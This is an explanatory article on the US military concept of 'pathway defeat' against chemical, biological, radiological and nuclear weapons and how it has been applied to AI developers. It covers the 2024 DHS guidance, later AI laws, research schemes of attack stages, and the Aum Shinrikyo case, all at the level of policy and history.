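# Pathway defeat: stopping AI-assisted chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks before they are carried out

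## What is pathway defeat?

Pathway defeat is a strategy to stop people from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. It puts obstacles along the whole route to a weapon, starting as early as possible, ideally while the weapon is still only an idea.

Pathway defeat is a term used in US military planning. The Department of Defense (2014) made early action of this kind a main theme of its *Strategy for Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction* and gave the definition that later military writers quote. It defined weapons of mass destruction as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons that can cause mass casualties or a comparable degree of destruction. These weapons differ widely in their effects. A radiological device, for instance, spreads radioactive material or exposes people to it without a nuclear explosion, and does far less damage than a nuclear bomb. Stanfield (2017),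 in *Lost in Translation*, a master's thesis from the US Naval Postgraduate School, pointed out that grouping them together causes practical problems, because chemical barrel bombs in Syria and a Russian biological programme call for entirely different responses.

### The 2014 definition

The Department of Defense defined pathway defeat in its glossary as "deliberate actions against actors of concern and their networks". These actions are meant to "delay, disrupt, destroy, or otherwise complicate" efforts to conceive, develop, possess and spread these weapons and the related expertise, materials, technologies and means of delivery.

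An "actor of concern" is a state or non-state actor whose activities pose a clear potential threat to the strategic objectives of the United States if nobody deals with them. The term covers both governments and terrorist groups. Pathway defeat can begin only after somebody has judged that a particular actor meets this definition.

The department did not define the four verbs individually, and they overlap. In their plain meaning, to delay is to make the actor lose time, to disrupt is to break something the actor may be able to mend, and to destroy is to remove it. "Otherwise complicate" covers almost anything that makes the work harder. So a measure can count as pathway defeat without making the weapon impossible to build. A critic of some barrier may well be right that a determined person could get round it, but under this definition the barrier should be judged by how much time and effort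 the detour would add.

The definition covers only the stages before an attack. The department had a broader term, "countering WMD", which also covers the use of weapons and its effects, and a separate one, "WMD defeat", for action against a weapon that an adversary already has. The definition of pathway defeat includes the word "possession", although elsewhere in the strategy the department confined pathway defeat to the time before acquisition. The word probably refers to the aim of preventing possession.

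The list begins with "conceptualization", the forming of the idea. The department reasoned that an actor's intentions can often still be changed and depend on the surrounding security situation, and that early measures reduce the need for later ones with higher political, military and humanitarian risks. In his foreword, the defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, also tied the emphasis on prevention to tight budgets. *DOD Broadens, Updates Strategy for Countering WMD* (Pellerin, 2014) reported that a senior official told journalists at the launch that players come away from every war game involving such weapons wanting to do more to prevent the situation from arising. That is a good reason to want prevention, but it is not evidence that prevention works.

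The US Army's June 2017 definition of counter-WMD operations, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2017), matches the department's definition of countering WMD almost word for word but starts later, with "research" instead of "conceptualization". Soldiers might prefer this starting point because research involves people, premises and purchases, while an idea may leave no trace.

### Networks and layers

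Stanfield reduced the pathway to three basic steps, which are the intent to acquire or develop a weapon, proliferation, and use. The Department of Defense instead described pathways as networks of links among individuals, groups, organisations and government bodies, through which actors conceive, develop, possess and pass on weapons. These networks include ideas, materials, technologies, facilities, processes, products and events. Pathway defeat targets particular nodes, or points in the network, and the links between them, especially the hubs on which much else depends.

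A network is harder to block than a single road because an actor who loses one supplier may find another. Networks are also hard to detect, since much of what passes through them has legitimate uses. The department warned that lawful activity, including programmes for defence against CBRN weapons, can hide an illicit effort. Anyone trying to break a link must first find it and then distinguish it from ordinary trade and science.

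In *Special Operations Forces and Counterproliferation*, Thompson (2018) distinguishes pathway defeat from counterproliferation, the older term for action against weapons that already exist, by its focus on networks and prevention. One of his historical cases is Operation Gunnerside, a 1943 raid in which Norwegian commandos wrecked equipment at a heavy-water plant that the German nuclear programme relied on. The plant was a good node to target because the programme needed it and could not quickly replace it, which is true of few nodes.

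Because most are not, the department wanted many barriers. It wrote that pathway defeat measures should be layered and should impose costs and setbacks that are "recurring, collectively reinforcing, and enduring". Suppose that a would-be attacker has to pass five barriers, and that each stops half of the people who reach it. If the barriers work independently, about three attempts in a hundred get past all five. If instead a single skill or well-placed friend is enough to get a person past every barrier, half of all attempts succeed, because the last four barriers stop no one who passed the first.

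To be "collectively reinforcing", barriers must be more than independent. A setback at one should also make the next harder to pass. For example, a group that cannot buy a finished item has to make it, which takes more people, space and time, and each of these can give investigators another chance to notice. But barriers can also fail together, and the department presented reinforcement as a design aim, without cases or figures to show that an attacker's difficulties do add up in this way.

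### What pathway defeat leaves to other policies

The Department of Defense placed pathway defeat alongside several other kinds of policy. To see how they differ, suppose a small extremist group hopes to obtain a chemical weapon.

A government that eases the conflict angering the group is reducing incentives, because it weakens the group's wish for the weapon. With states, the department's instruments for this include treaties, sanctions and security guarantees, which let an ally feel safe without such weapons. A rule that every buyer of a certain chemical must hold a licence is a supply control. It applies to farmers and factories as much as to the group, and it works even if nobody has heard of the group. Officers who learn that a particular go-between is buying for the group, and who intercept the purchase, are practising pathway defeat. If the group still gets its weapon, a threat of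 retaliation may deter its use, as may defences good enough to make an attack look pointless. The work after an attack is rescue, medical care, decontamination and forensic investigation to find out who did it.

These categories overlap somewhat. The department listed pathway defeat and supply controls together as ways of raising barriers, and it observed that strong defences against an attack also discourage people from seeking the weapon. Still, acting on an identified network is different from acting on everyone who handles something dangerous, and the distinction becomes awkward when AI companies are involved.

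### The strategy after 2014

On paper, the new strategy shifted considerably toward prevention. The official whom Pellerin quoted contrasted it with earlier documents, which had focused more on military options in the later phases of a crisis. Yet the official's fullest example of the approach was the *Cape Ray*, a ship fitted out to turn part of Syria's chemical stockpile into low-level hazardous waste. Those weapons already existed, so the ship's work came far too late to illustrate pathway defeat.

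Military officers who studied the issue over the next few years were unimpressed. Stanfield judged that the department's contribution to preventing proliferation had stayed "largely unchanged" until August 2016, when President Obama gave US Special Operations Command the job of coordinating military plans in this field. Two years later, Frossard, Hoyng and Nixon (2018) found in *Theater Special Operations Command's Role in Nuclear Counterproliferation* that tangible progress had been slow and that few people in the bodies set up to help understood the problem. Thompson noticed that writers on the subject generally favoured acting early but wrote comparatively little about how to do it, though he allowed that secrecy partly explains this. These are all master's theses based on unclassified sources. Such sources might never record a successful operation against a weapons network, so the theses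 are better evidence about organisation than about results.

*The CWMD Strategy Gap* (Kosal, 2018) is the best-known version of the complaint that strategy had run ahead of what the forces could do, though it addresses a rather different problem. It examines ten cases, including the disarmament of Iraq and Libya, the Chernobyl and Fukushima disasters, and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve agent in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Kosal rated each case by what it demanded of the responding forces, such as arriving quickly and having specialised skills. She found that capabilities in the major cases were often improvised after the event. The responders had also worked in permissive or semi-permissive environments, and she thought future operations were unlikely to be so easy.

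Kosal called prevention "laudable" but worried that the policy community focused on it while the capacity to seize and eliminate existing weapons lagged behind. Taken at face value, her concern supports putting more effort into the late stages of the pathway. Her choice of cases also favours those stages, since she looked mainly for operations that depended on ground forces. Ten such cases can show a lot about gaps in response but very little about whether early obstacles work.

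The next strategy (Department of Defense, 2023) shifted the emphasis again, taking China and Russia as its main concerns. It set four priorities: to defend the homeland, deter the use of such weapons, enable US forces to fight and prevail in a contaminated environment, and prevent new threats. Prevention had been the leading theme in 2014, but the department now called it an "important supporting component". The strategy still listed terrorist groups as a persistent threat, though a less dynamic one than the great powers. It mentioned pathway defeat in only one sentence, as something to pursue with allies and partners.

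The military has kept the idea. A revised edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-40*, the doctrine for this field, lists pathway defeat as a specialised activity alongside WMD defeat. In its 2023 strategy, the department wrote that potential adversaries had learned from traditional American methods and were adapting to them, for example by bringing their supply chains inside their own borders. This bears on the theory of layered costs, because a barrier that an adversary has had years to study may hinder that adversary only once.

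### Two meanings of "off-ramp"

People who write about preventing attacks use "off-ramp", the American term for a motorway exit, in two senses that are easy to confuse. The first is a point at which someone chooses to turn back. The Department of Defense used the word this way in 2023, when it suggested that a leader who cannot get what he wants by escalating may come to "view off-ramps more favorably". The second is a point at which someone else stops them, whether or not they want to stop. In 2024, the head of the Department of Homeland Security's weapons-of-mass-destruction office applied pathway defeat to AI and spoke of off-ramps at the stage of the idea, at the stage of getting a formula and later, which could include both kinds.

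A person who runs into a barrier still wants the weapon and may look for another way to get it, but a person who has decided to give up does not need to be stopped again unless he changes his mind. To see whether barriers work, one can look for failed attempts. Evidence that people gave up would have to come from abandoned intentions, which are very hard to count.

Barriers can also lead people to give up, because quitting begins to look sensible when every step is harder or more expensive than expected. This is roughly the mechanism that the Department of Defense described in 2023, though it is unclear how often it works on terrorists. In 2014 the department regarded highly motivated non-state actors as difficult to dissuade or deter, and concluded that it was essential to deny them access to every source of such weapons. Its 2014 strategy also treated dissuasion mostly as a matter of incentives,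 so on a strict reading only the barriers count as pathway defeat. That reading is hard to apply at the "conceptualization" stage, where the only way to complicate an idea may be to make the person who has it reconsider.

### From known networks to unknown users

The 2014 strategy contained nothing about AI, and its successor mentioned AI mainly in lists of emerging technologies that might help attackers or defenders. Applying pathway defeat to AI requires a few more terms. A language model is a computer system, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes answers to what a user types; chatbots run on such models. The developer is the company or laboratory that trains the model and often also runs the service through which people use it. A safeguard is any measure a developer takes to reduce misuse of a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests or closing a user's account.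 Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of success, or in the harm done, compared with the same person working without the AI system, so somebody who could have found the same answer in a library has gained very little. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run outside the developer's supervision, because its parameters (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it behaves) are publicly available.

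Military pathway defeat begins with an adversary. Stanfield recommended that agencies organise around specific threat pathways, as they had in Iraq, where they cooperated well once they agreed to fight one named network, al-Qaeda in Iraq, rather than terrorism in general. An AI developer can seldom follow that advice. It may serve millions of people, most of whom it knows only by an email address or a payment card, and it first sees a question that a student, a novelist, a toxicologist or a poisoner might ask.

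Because so few users are planning attacks, even an accurate monitoring system would flag mostly innocent people. If a service has ten million users, ten of whom are planning an attack, a system that catches all ten and wrongly flags one innocent user in a thousand would flag about 10,010 people, about 10,000 of them innocent. These figures are invented and generous to the system. An intelligence service that starts from a known network has a milder form of this problem because it doesn't screen most of the population.

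The tools differ as well. A developer can do three of the four things in the 2014 definition: delay, disrupt and complicate. It can decline to answer, restrict what certain users may do, end an account or alert the authorities, but it cannot raid a laboratory or seize a shipment. It also sees only part of the network, and may have access to the chat but not know about the purchases, premises or accomplices.

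Much of what developers do is closer to a supply control than to pathway defeat in the original sense. Like the licence rule for the chemical, a model that refuses a dangerous question from everyone requires no suspect and somewhat hinders honest toxicologists too. Closing the account of a person who has shown an intention to kill is closer to the 2014 definition. The two measures require different evidence and do different kinds of harm when they go wrong, so it is a little unfortunate that one name now covers both.

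The developer has one advantage that the planners of 2014 lacked. People who are only considering an attack may discuss it with a chatbot long before they buy anything or recruit anyone. If they use the developer's service, this "conceptualization" leaves a written record there. If they run an open-weight model on a private computer, the developer has no such record and must build any protections into the model before release.

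## What did the US government ask AI developers to do?

In 2024 the US government asked AI developers to test their models for dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, and to protect the models from theft. It also wanted a common standard for answers that no model should give. These measures were voluntary, and many of its other proposals were addressed to others, such as people who run scientific databases and laboratories.

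The advice began with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It directed the Department of Homeland Security to assess how AI might help people make CBRN weapons and to recommend a response. The department gave the work to its Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction (CWMD) Office, which trained and equipped police, border officers and others to detect such weapons before anyone used them. The office finished its report in late April 2024, when the Department of Homeland Security (2024) pointed the public to a fact sheet. The full report, 24 pages long according to MeriTalk, came out in June.

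Mary Ellen Callahan, the assistant secretary who led the office, told the podcast Washington AI Network (2024) that, for the report, her staff had talked to every major developer of large language models, as well as allied governments, trade associations and academics. Her staff concentrated on chemical and biological weapons, partly because the Department of Energy was writing a separate, classified report on nuclear threats. Another reason, Callahan said in FedScoop's *DHS official* (May 2024), was that much chemistry and biology was on the open web, where AI models could absorb it, while nuclear research was often on closed networks.

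Callahan said on the podcast that AI had "not yet made creating a chemical or biological threat easier", and that she wanted standards in place now instead of in five years. Axios' *DHS* (2024) reported that the office found high failure rates and invented answers in some chemical and biological models but expected them to become more accurate with further development. These judgements apply to the models of early 2024.

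### Callahan's off-ramps

Callahan said that working on the report had made her "more sanguine". One reason, she explained in GZERO Media's *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat*, was that physically creating these weapons remains hard, so there are chokepoints. A chokepoint is a step that most routes to a weapon require and that someone can control. A person with good instructions may still lack the materials, equipment or skill.

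She then said that her office was trying to build "pathway defeat" into its guidance for AI developers and others. Pathway defeat would involve off-ramps "where we can defeat the adversaries", perhaps early, while they are still forming ideas and "not even able to get a new formula", or at other stages in the development of a threat. The word "defeat" suggests that somebody else stops the attacker, not that the attacker decides to turn back.

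The three-stage description of idea, formula and later work comes from this one brief answer. GZERO Media edited the interview for clarity and length, and an editor inserted the words "so they're", which connect the idea to the formula. With those words, the sentence describes a single early off-ramp that stops a person from ever getting a formula, but it could just as well describe two without them. Callahan did not define the stages or say which measures belonged to which. The stages are hardly official doctrine, but they are a convenient way to sort measures.

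The phrase "pathway defeat" may also have been Callahan's own description of the work. Neither FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* nor Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) includes it, although both quote the report repeatedly. But like the military definition, the report starts at an early stage of an attack. Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) quotes its warning about "malign actors’ enhanced ability to conceptualize and conduct CBRN attacks".

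### The recommendations and their stages

Sorting the recommendations requires slightly more precise definitions than Callahan gave. Ideation is the stage when someone considers an attack and chooses a type of weapon. Formula acquisition is when they obtain the technical information. Execution is everything afterwards, from getting materials to delivering the weapon.

The office proposed criteria for excluding or protecting sensitive data in public databases that AI could train on. Its example, according to FedScoop, was genetic sequences associated with disease or toxicity. This measure addresses formula acquisition, because a model that was not trained on dangerous material can reveal less of it. Database owners would have to act first, though Callahan also wanted developers to leave such material out of their models. She conceded to FedScoop that it would be "very hard to protect that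 existing content" on the internet, so exclusion was likely to help most with data not yet published.

Callahan wanted know-your-customer checks for databases behind paywalls. The term comes from banking and means finding out who a client is before serving them. The report also mentioned such checks for high-risk tools and services. MeriTalk's examples of tools that needed stricter access are biological design software and programs for planning how to make a chemical. These checks are another barrier at the formula stage. They would stop a stranger with no plausible reason for access, but probably not a working scientist who hid their purpose.

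The office also wanted the federal government to create evaluation standards for language models, consisting of questions and thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses". FedScoop could not tell from the report what this would entail. The proposal best fits the formula acquisition stage, since an answer is most obviously dangerous when it supplies technical information. Depending on the questions, a standard could also cover ideation, such as advice on choosing a weapon, or execution, such as help with practical work that has gone wrong.

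The pathway has no separate stage for pre-release testing. The office wanted a standard framework for third parties to evaluate models before release and "red-team" them, which means attacking a model as a malicious user might to find its weaknesses. Reporting of hazards would continue after release. These tests do not hinder an attacker directly, but developers can use them to learn where on the pathway their models would help one.

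Callahan told Washington AI Network that developers were approaching this work in very different ways. Some had hired chemists and biologists, some relied on their usual safety and security staff, and some asked the government to look at their models. She said the government would give companies guidelines and benchmarks, and that the report did not recommend that it red-team private models itself. The office also suggested training evaluators and red teams in CBRN threats, provided they passed background checks or obtained security clearances.

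Safe-harbour reporting would give people who report a danger protection from prosecution. Callahan was thinking of laboratory staff and sellers who notice something odd, and of researchers who accidentally create a new threat. Most tips from staff and sellers would concern the execution stage, because that is when an attacker has to buy things and deal with other people. A researcher's accidental discovery might come earlier, at the formula stage. This proposal is the closest of them all to pathway defeat in the military sense, because a tip can lead investigators to a particular person.

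In the last of its main proposals, which also concerns execution, the office suggested that biological laboratories consider making an official responsible for guarding the "digital-to-physical frontier", the line between a design on a screen and a real substance. In May 2024 Callahan told FedScoop that AI help with a new compound was still mostly confined to the computer. She thought the risk of it crossing into real life was probably three to five years away, or roughly 2027 to 2029. According to Defense One, the office also worried that someone could secretly develop weapons components in cloud labs, where customers run experiments remotely, and it called for more oversight of who gets access.

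The office also made two recommendations about controlling the models themselves. It wanted safeguards against the theft or leakage of model weights (a model's parameters) and government support for "granular release practices", which presumably means sharing some parts of a model and withholding others. These measures matter at every stage because a developer cannot supervise a private copy. Callahan told GZERO Media that open-source models were not the report's focus and that she cared more about what data a model contained. Axios, however, interpreted the report as arguing that open models would make it easier to engineer pathogens.

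None of these measures directly addressed ideation, even though Callahan had named it as a place for off-ramps. They gave developers advice on testing and security and referred to standards that the government had not yet written.

### Why guidance came before law

Callahan started from the voluntary safety commitments that leading AI companies had made to the White House in 2023, which she found "pretty generic". She thought the companies wanted to do a good job but did not quite know how. If that is right, guidance is a sensible remedy.

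Callahan also gave FedScoop reasons for not starting with a new law. Regulation is reactive, she said, and probably addresses "yesterday's problem", a view she attributed to Biden and to Alejandro Mayorkas, the homeland security secretary. She added that existing laws on export controls, intellectual property and foreign investment could already apply to some misuse. Many agencies shared responsibility for these laws, which she considered a weakness because there was no unified front, but also a strength because the government could approach a problem from several directions. Congress could fill the gaps once somebody had found them.

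The existing laws were weaker than this suggests. Defense One quotes the office's own report as warning of "known limitations" in US biological and chemical security regulations and their enforcement. When Callahan told GZERO Media which laws were useful, she included the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, which set security rules for high-risk chemical sites. Those rules had lapsed in July 2023, and she said it would be great to have them on the books.

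Callahan's most interesting argument was a comparison with online advertising, which she had worked on in the early 2000s. Companies that chose advertisements according to people's interests wanted to avoid legislation, so they agreed among themselves to disclose what they were doing and let people opt out. The standards were loose, each company applied them differently, and there was no real enforcement. Callahan said this led to "a race to the bottom", in which companies claimed to comply without really doing so. She concluded that AI developers needed clear and consistent standards from the start.

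Tammy Haddad, the podcast's host, objected that nobody was really judging whether AI companies kept their voluntary commitments. Callahan answered with the advertising example, but it supports Haddad's objection as much as Callahan's answer. The advertising scheme had loose standards and no enforcement, and better guidance fixes only the loose standards. A company with an excellent benchmark can still skip the test when a rival is about to release a new model.

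Callahan suggested that companies that broke their commitments could face civil penalties under existing law, though she named no statute or case. Common standards would also make it easier to see which companies were falling short. But the protection from prosecution in her proposed safe harbour probably depended on legislation, because voluntary guidance cannot provide it. She acknowledged that this part "may need regulation".

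### What was left by 2026

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. This also ended the order's firmer demand, which required companies training the most powerful models to tell the government about their plans and share their safety test results.

Callahan had expected her guidance to reach developers mainly through the AI Safety Institute, a new body within the Department of Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In July 2024, NIST published a draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, known as AI 800-1. The draft advises developers to anticipate how people might misuse a planned model, measure that risk, guard the model against theft, release it only when they can manage the risk, and watch for misuse afterwards. NIST added an appendix on chemical and biological misuse in a second draft in January 2025. AI 800-1 is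 much closer to a set of instructions for developers than the Homeland Security report was, but it too is voluntary, and it was still a draft when Trump took office.

In June 2025 the Department of Commerce renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. This dropped "safety" from the name, but the department told the centre to make voluntary agreements with developers and to lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks, including biological and chemical ones. The institute had already signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to new models before and after release. Pre-release testing has probably survived best of the CWMD Office's recommendations, and the government has gone further than the office proposed by testing models itself.

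The CWMD Office no longer exists. It first faced closure while its staff were working on the AI report, but Congress extended its life. When it faced closure again, Callahan, who had left in 2025, defended it in *The US can’t afford to dismantle DHS’s Weapons of Mass Destruction Office*, published in The Hill, arguing that it cost less than 1 per cent of the department's budget and that no state could prepare for such attacks alone. *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (Coyle, 2026) reported in May 2026 that the office's functions, money and staff had been dispersed around the department and that a civil-service coordinator had replaced the assistant secretary.

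Coyle's inquiry began with a LinkedIn post by a former training manager at the office, but the appropriations law supports his account. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations* (2026), the administration proposed dismantling the office and Congress agreed. Section 513 of Public Law 119-86, the spending act for fiscal year 2026, bars the department from certain reorganisations without explicit authorisation but makes an exception for this one. The statement accompanying the act directs where the office's programmes go, and the office no longer has its own appropriation.

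The office no longer exists, but its name still appears in the budget. In the act, U.S. Congress (2026) gave the Federal Emergency Management Agency $19.6 million for "Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Training, Exercises, and Readiness" and $34.5 million for Securing the Cities, a programme that helps cities detect nuclear and radiological material. *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026*, an explanatory statement from the Senate Appropriations Committee dated January 2026, lists about $38 million for radiation detectors under Customs and Border Protection.

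Coyle thought some of these transfers made sense but expected the work to lose influence without an assistant secretary in charge. He also pointed out that the statute establishing the office still needs rewriting. His post covers detectors and training but not the advice to AI developers, and it is unclear who took over that task.

### Duties with legal force

Other governments had turned some of the same requests into law. Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The act's preamble lists lower barriers to CBRN weapons as one of these risks. Developers can show they comply by signing a code of practice, which names CBRN as one of four risks that signatories must always assess. In August 2026 the European Commission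 gained the power to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. Catastrophic risks include a model giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, if this could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A company that does not follow its own plan can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. California has supplied the enforcement that Callahan's guidance lacked, but each company still writes its own plan, so there is no common standard of the kind she wanted. New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE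 Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026).

The White House still prefers voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force. An external auditor could partly meet Haddad's objection that nobody is judging the companies, but only if there is a clear standard to judge them by and companies that fail it face some consequence.

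## What lies between the idea and the attack?

A person planning an attack has to choose a weapon, learn how to make it, get the materials, produce it, turn the product into something usable and deliver it. Callahan told GZERO Media that there were "a lot of steps" between ideation and execution, but she did not list them. Other researchers have listed them for different purposes, which is the main reason their lists differ.

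### Four ways to divide the route

Bajema and Zarka (2025) divide the path to a nuclear, biological or chemical attack into five stages, all of which an actor has to master. Research and development produces the necessary knowledge. Acquisition means getting materials, equipment and somewhere to work, and production means scaling up. Weaponisation turns the product into a usable weapon, and delivery gets it to the target. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation published their study, *Revolution or Evolution?*, and a Pentagon agency paid for it.

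Like the US Army's 2017 definition, this list starts with research, so it leaves out the decision to seek a weapon. Bajema and Zarka discuss that decision separately, as intent, and complain that writers on AI tend to neglect it. They point out that groups compare these weapons with conventional ones, which are usually much easier to get and control.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) also lists five stages, but only for biological threats: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. OpenAI used them in an experiment with 100 people, all of whom could use the internet and half of whom could also use its GPT-4 model. Biosecurity specialists wrote one research task for each stage. To limit what any participant could learn, each task concerned a different process and biological agent (the organism or toxin that does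 the harm). This sensible precaution also meant that nobody had to use the result of one stage in the next.

*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed breakdown. Working with ten biosecurity experts, the researchers divided an attack with bacteria into 9 categories, 27 elements and 117 tasks. A benchmark is a standard set of test questions for comparing models. Seven experts and eight people with little or no biological training wrote questions an attacker might ask about each task, and the researchers kept 1,361 of them. They withheld the full task list from the public because it could serve as a blueprint for an attack.

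The four schemes line up roughly like this:

| Callahan | Bajema and Zarka | OpenAI | Ackerman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideation | – | Ideation | Bioweapon determination; target selection; agent determination |
| Formula acquisition | Research and development | – | Acquisition (knowledge) |
| Execution | Acquisition | Acquisition | Acquisition (everything else) |
| Execution | Production | Magnification | Production |
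| Execution | Weaponisation | Formulation | Weaponisation |
| Execution | Delivery | Release | Delivery and execution; attack enhancement |
| All stages | – | – | Operational security |

Some of the names are misleading. Ackerman and colleagues use "execution" only for the attack itself, and OpenAI's "formulation" comes after production and does not mean getting a formula.

Formula acquisition fits worst. OpenAI has no separate stage for it, since its participants were looking for information at every stage. Ackerman and colleagues list the acquisition of knowledge but give it no tasks, presumably because every question in their collection is an attempt to acquire knowledge. This is a weakness in the three-stage scheme, because an attacker still needs information after he first gets "the formula". If production fails, he needs to know why, and a developer that refused to help him at the start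 may have to refuse again months later.

Execution covers many tasks. Of the 117 tasks, 30 concern the choice of weapon, target and agent, and 13 concern keeping the plan secret throughout. The remaining 74 run from getting the materials to the end of the attack. These numbers don't measure difficulty, since one task may be harder than ten others put together, but they are a reason to specify which part of execution a safeguard is meant to obstruct.

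### Why the route is not a straight line

Ackerman and colleagues use the term "schema" instead of the usual "chain" because they found that the process was often non-linear, with feedback loops and several possible paths. For example, an attacker may choose an agent first and then a target to suit it, or do the reverse. After a failed test, the attacker may return to production or even to the choice of weapon.

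Their experts also marked each task as essential or helpful, and noted whether it depended on the agent, the objective or the path. These labels could help a defender find chokepoints, because a task essential on one path may not arise on another.

Attackers also differ in their expertise and aims. A government with a weapons programme already employs scientists and may want help only with an advanced technique, while a small extremist cell will probably aim for a much simpler agent and ask basic questions. Someone who copies an old method can skip most of the research. Bajema and Zarka's experts thought most non-state groups would do this, and that analysts tend to expect too much novelty from them.

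An insider may skip even more steps. In autumn 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax bacteria to American news organisations and senators, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory who had worked with anthrax for years. He killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. A National Research Council review later found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the bacteria came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker already had the material, the skill and the laboratory, and barriers against outsiders would have done little to stop him.

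### The main barrier for each type of weapon

The main barrier to building a nuclear weapon is the material. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and Bajema and Zarka describe acquiring and processing it as the fundamental challenge, requiring vast resources and infrastructure. Only states have done this. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the Japanese cult bought land in Australia to look for uranium, but any it found would have needed extensive processing before it could be used in a weapon.

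Radiological weapons need no such industry, and none of the three studies covers them. Here too the main barrier is getting the material, in this case a strong radioactive source, without getting caught or suffering serious radiation injury. But such sources are used in medicine and industry, so many more people have access to them than to plutonium. Chechen separatists obtained radioactive caesium but used it only to frighten people. In 1995 they left a container of it in a Moscow park and told a television crew where to find it.

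With chemical weapons, the difficulty is spread more evenly. Bajema and Zarka mention the difficulty of getting large quantities of precursors, the chemicals used to make other chemicals, and the high risk of accidental exposure or discovery. Turning the product into an effective weapon also takes practical experience. Restricting materials is probably the best single barrier, since a trained chemist already has some of the skill but still has to buy the ingredients from someone.

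The main barrier to biological weapons is skill, above all in production. Living organisms are unpredictable, and an attacker has to grow them and keep them alive and harmful. Bleek thinks that obtaining the agent is probably the greatest hurdle, followed by spreading it. But Bleek also writes that isolating and sustaining organisms takes specialised practical knowledge, so even obtaining a usable agent depends partly on skill.

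### Where Aum Shinrikyo failed

Aum Shinrikyo made the best-documented attempt by a non-state group. Japanese investigators had concentrated on its chemical weapons, because those had killed people, and had apparently never questioned its members in detail about the biological ones. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues filled this gap in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011) by interviewing former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. Much of Bleek's account comes from the same research, which he worked on in its early stages, so the two accounts should not count as independent confirmation.

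The cult had advantages that few groups can match. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, and it was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Its leaders included a doctor, and the head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology.

In 1990 the Aum cult sprayed what it hoped was botulinum toxin near two US naval bases, an airport, the Japanese parliament and other targets. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, and the cult had good reason to expect this because mice exposed to the liquid had shown no ill effects. In 1993 it released anthrax bacteria from the roof of one of its buildings, and neighbours complained about the smell. In both cases, Bleek thinks the most likely explanation is that Aum never had bacteria capable of doing harm. He also thinks its production and spraying were so crude that it would probably have failed even with harmful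 bacteria.

In autumn 1990, police arrested three of the cult's leaders for buying land fraudulently. The police did not know that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant there. Expecting a raid, the cult dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. It resumed work in 1992 with anthrax, and when that failed it went back to botulinum toxin.

The arrests accidentally diverted the cult from the path to an attack, but only for a while. The authorities missed a better chance in 1993, when police called out about the smell took samples but didn't test them until after the subway attack. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that Danzig's team considered Japanese law enforcement "remarkably lax", yet found that even its occasional actions had severely disrupted the weapons programmes. Danzig attributed the disruption partly to the cult's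 own paranoia.

The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, eventually decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. By then the cult had pursued chemical weapons alongside biological ones, and it used those instead. Its nerve agent attacks in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 20 people and made thousands ill. Danzig's explanation was that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe. The equipment and materials were also easy to buy at the time.

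This comparison is unusually informative because the same organisation, with the same money and motives, succeeded with one kind of weapon and failed with the other. But its people were not equally suited to both. Its chief biologist had trained on viruses and was trying to grow bacteria, so a group with a good bacteriologist and a poor chemist might have had the opposite results.

Danzig and colleagues, in a passage quoted in the Fox News article *Study*, wrote that terrorists need time and will use it for trial and error, which brings risks of its own. In Aum's case, delay gave the police more opportunities to notice the group but also gave the group more attempts, so slowing an attacker down is most useful when someone is looking for him.

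### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey. An experienced baker can tell by touch when dough is ready, but a beginner with the same recipe may not know what to feel for.

The fullest account of its role is *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), for which Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons proliferation, interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists. She argued that lack of access to this kind of expertise is the greatest barrier to making biological weapons. Programmes were slow and expensive, and they rarely achieved what their sponsors expected, however much the sponsors invested.

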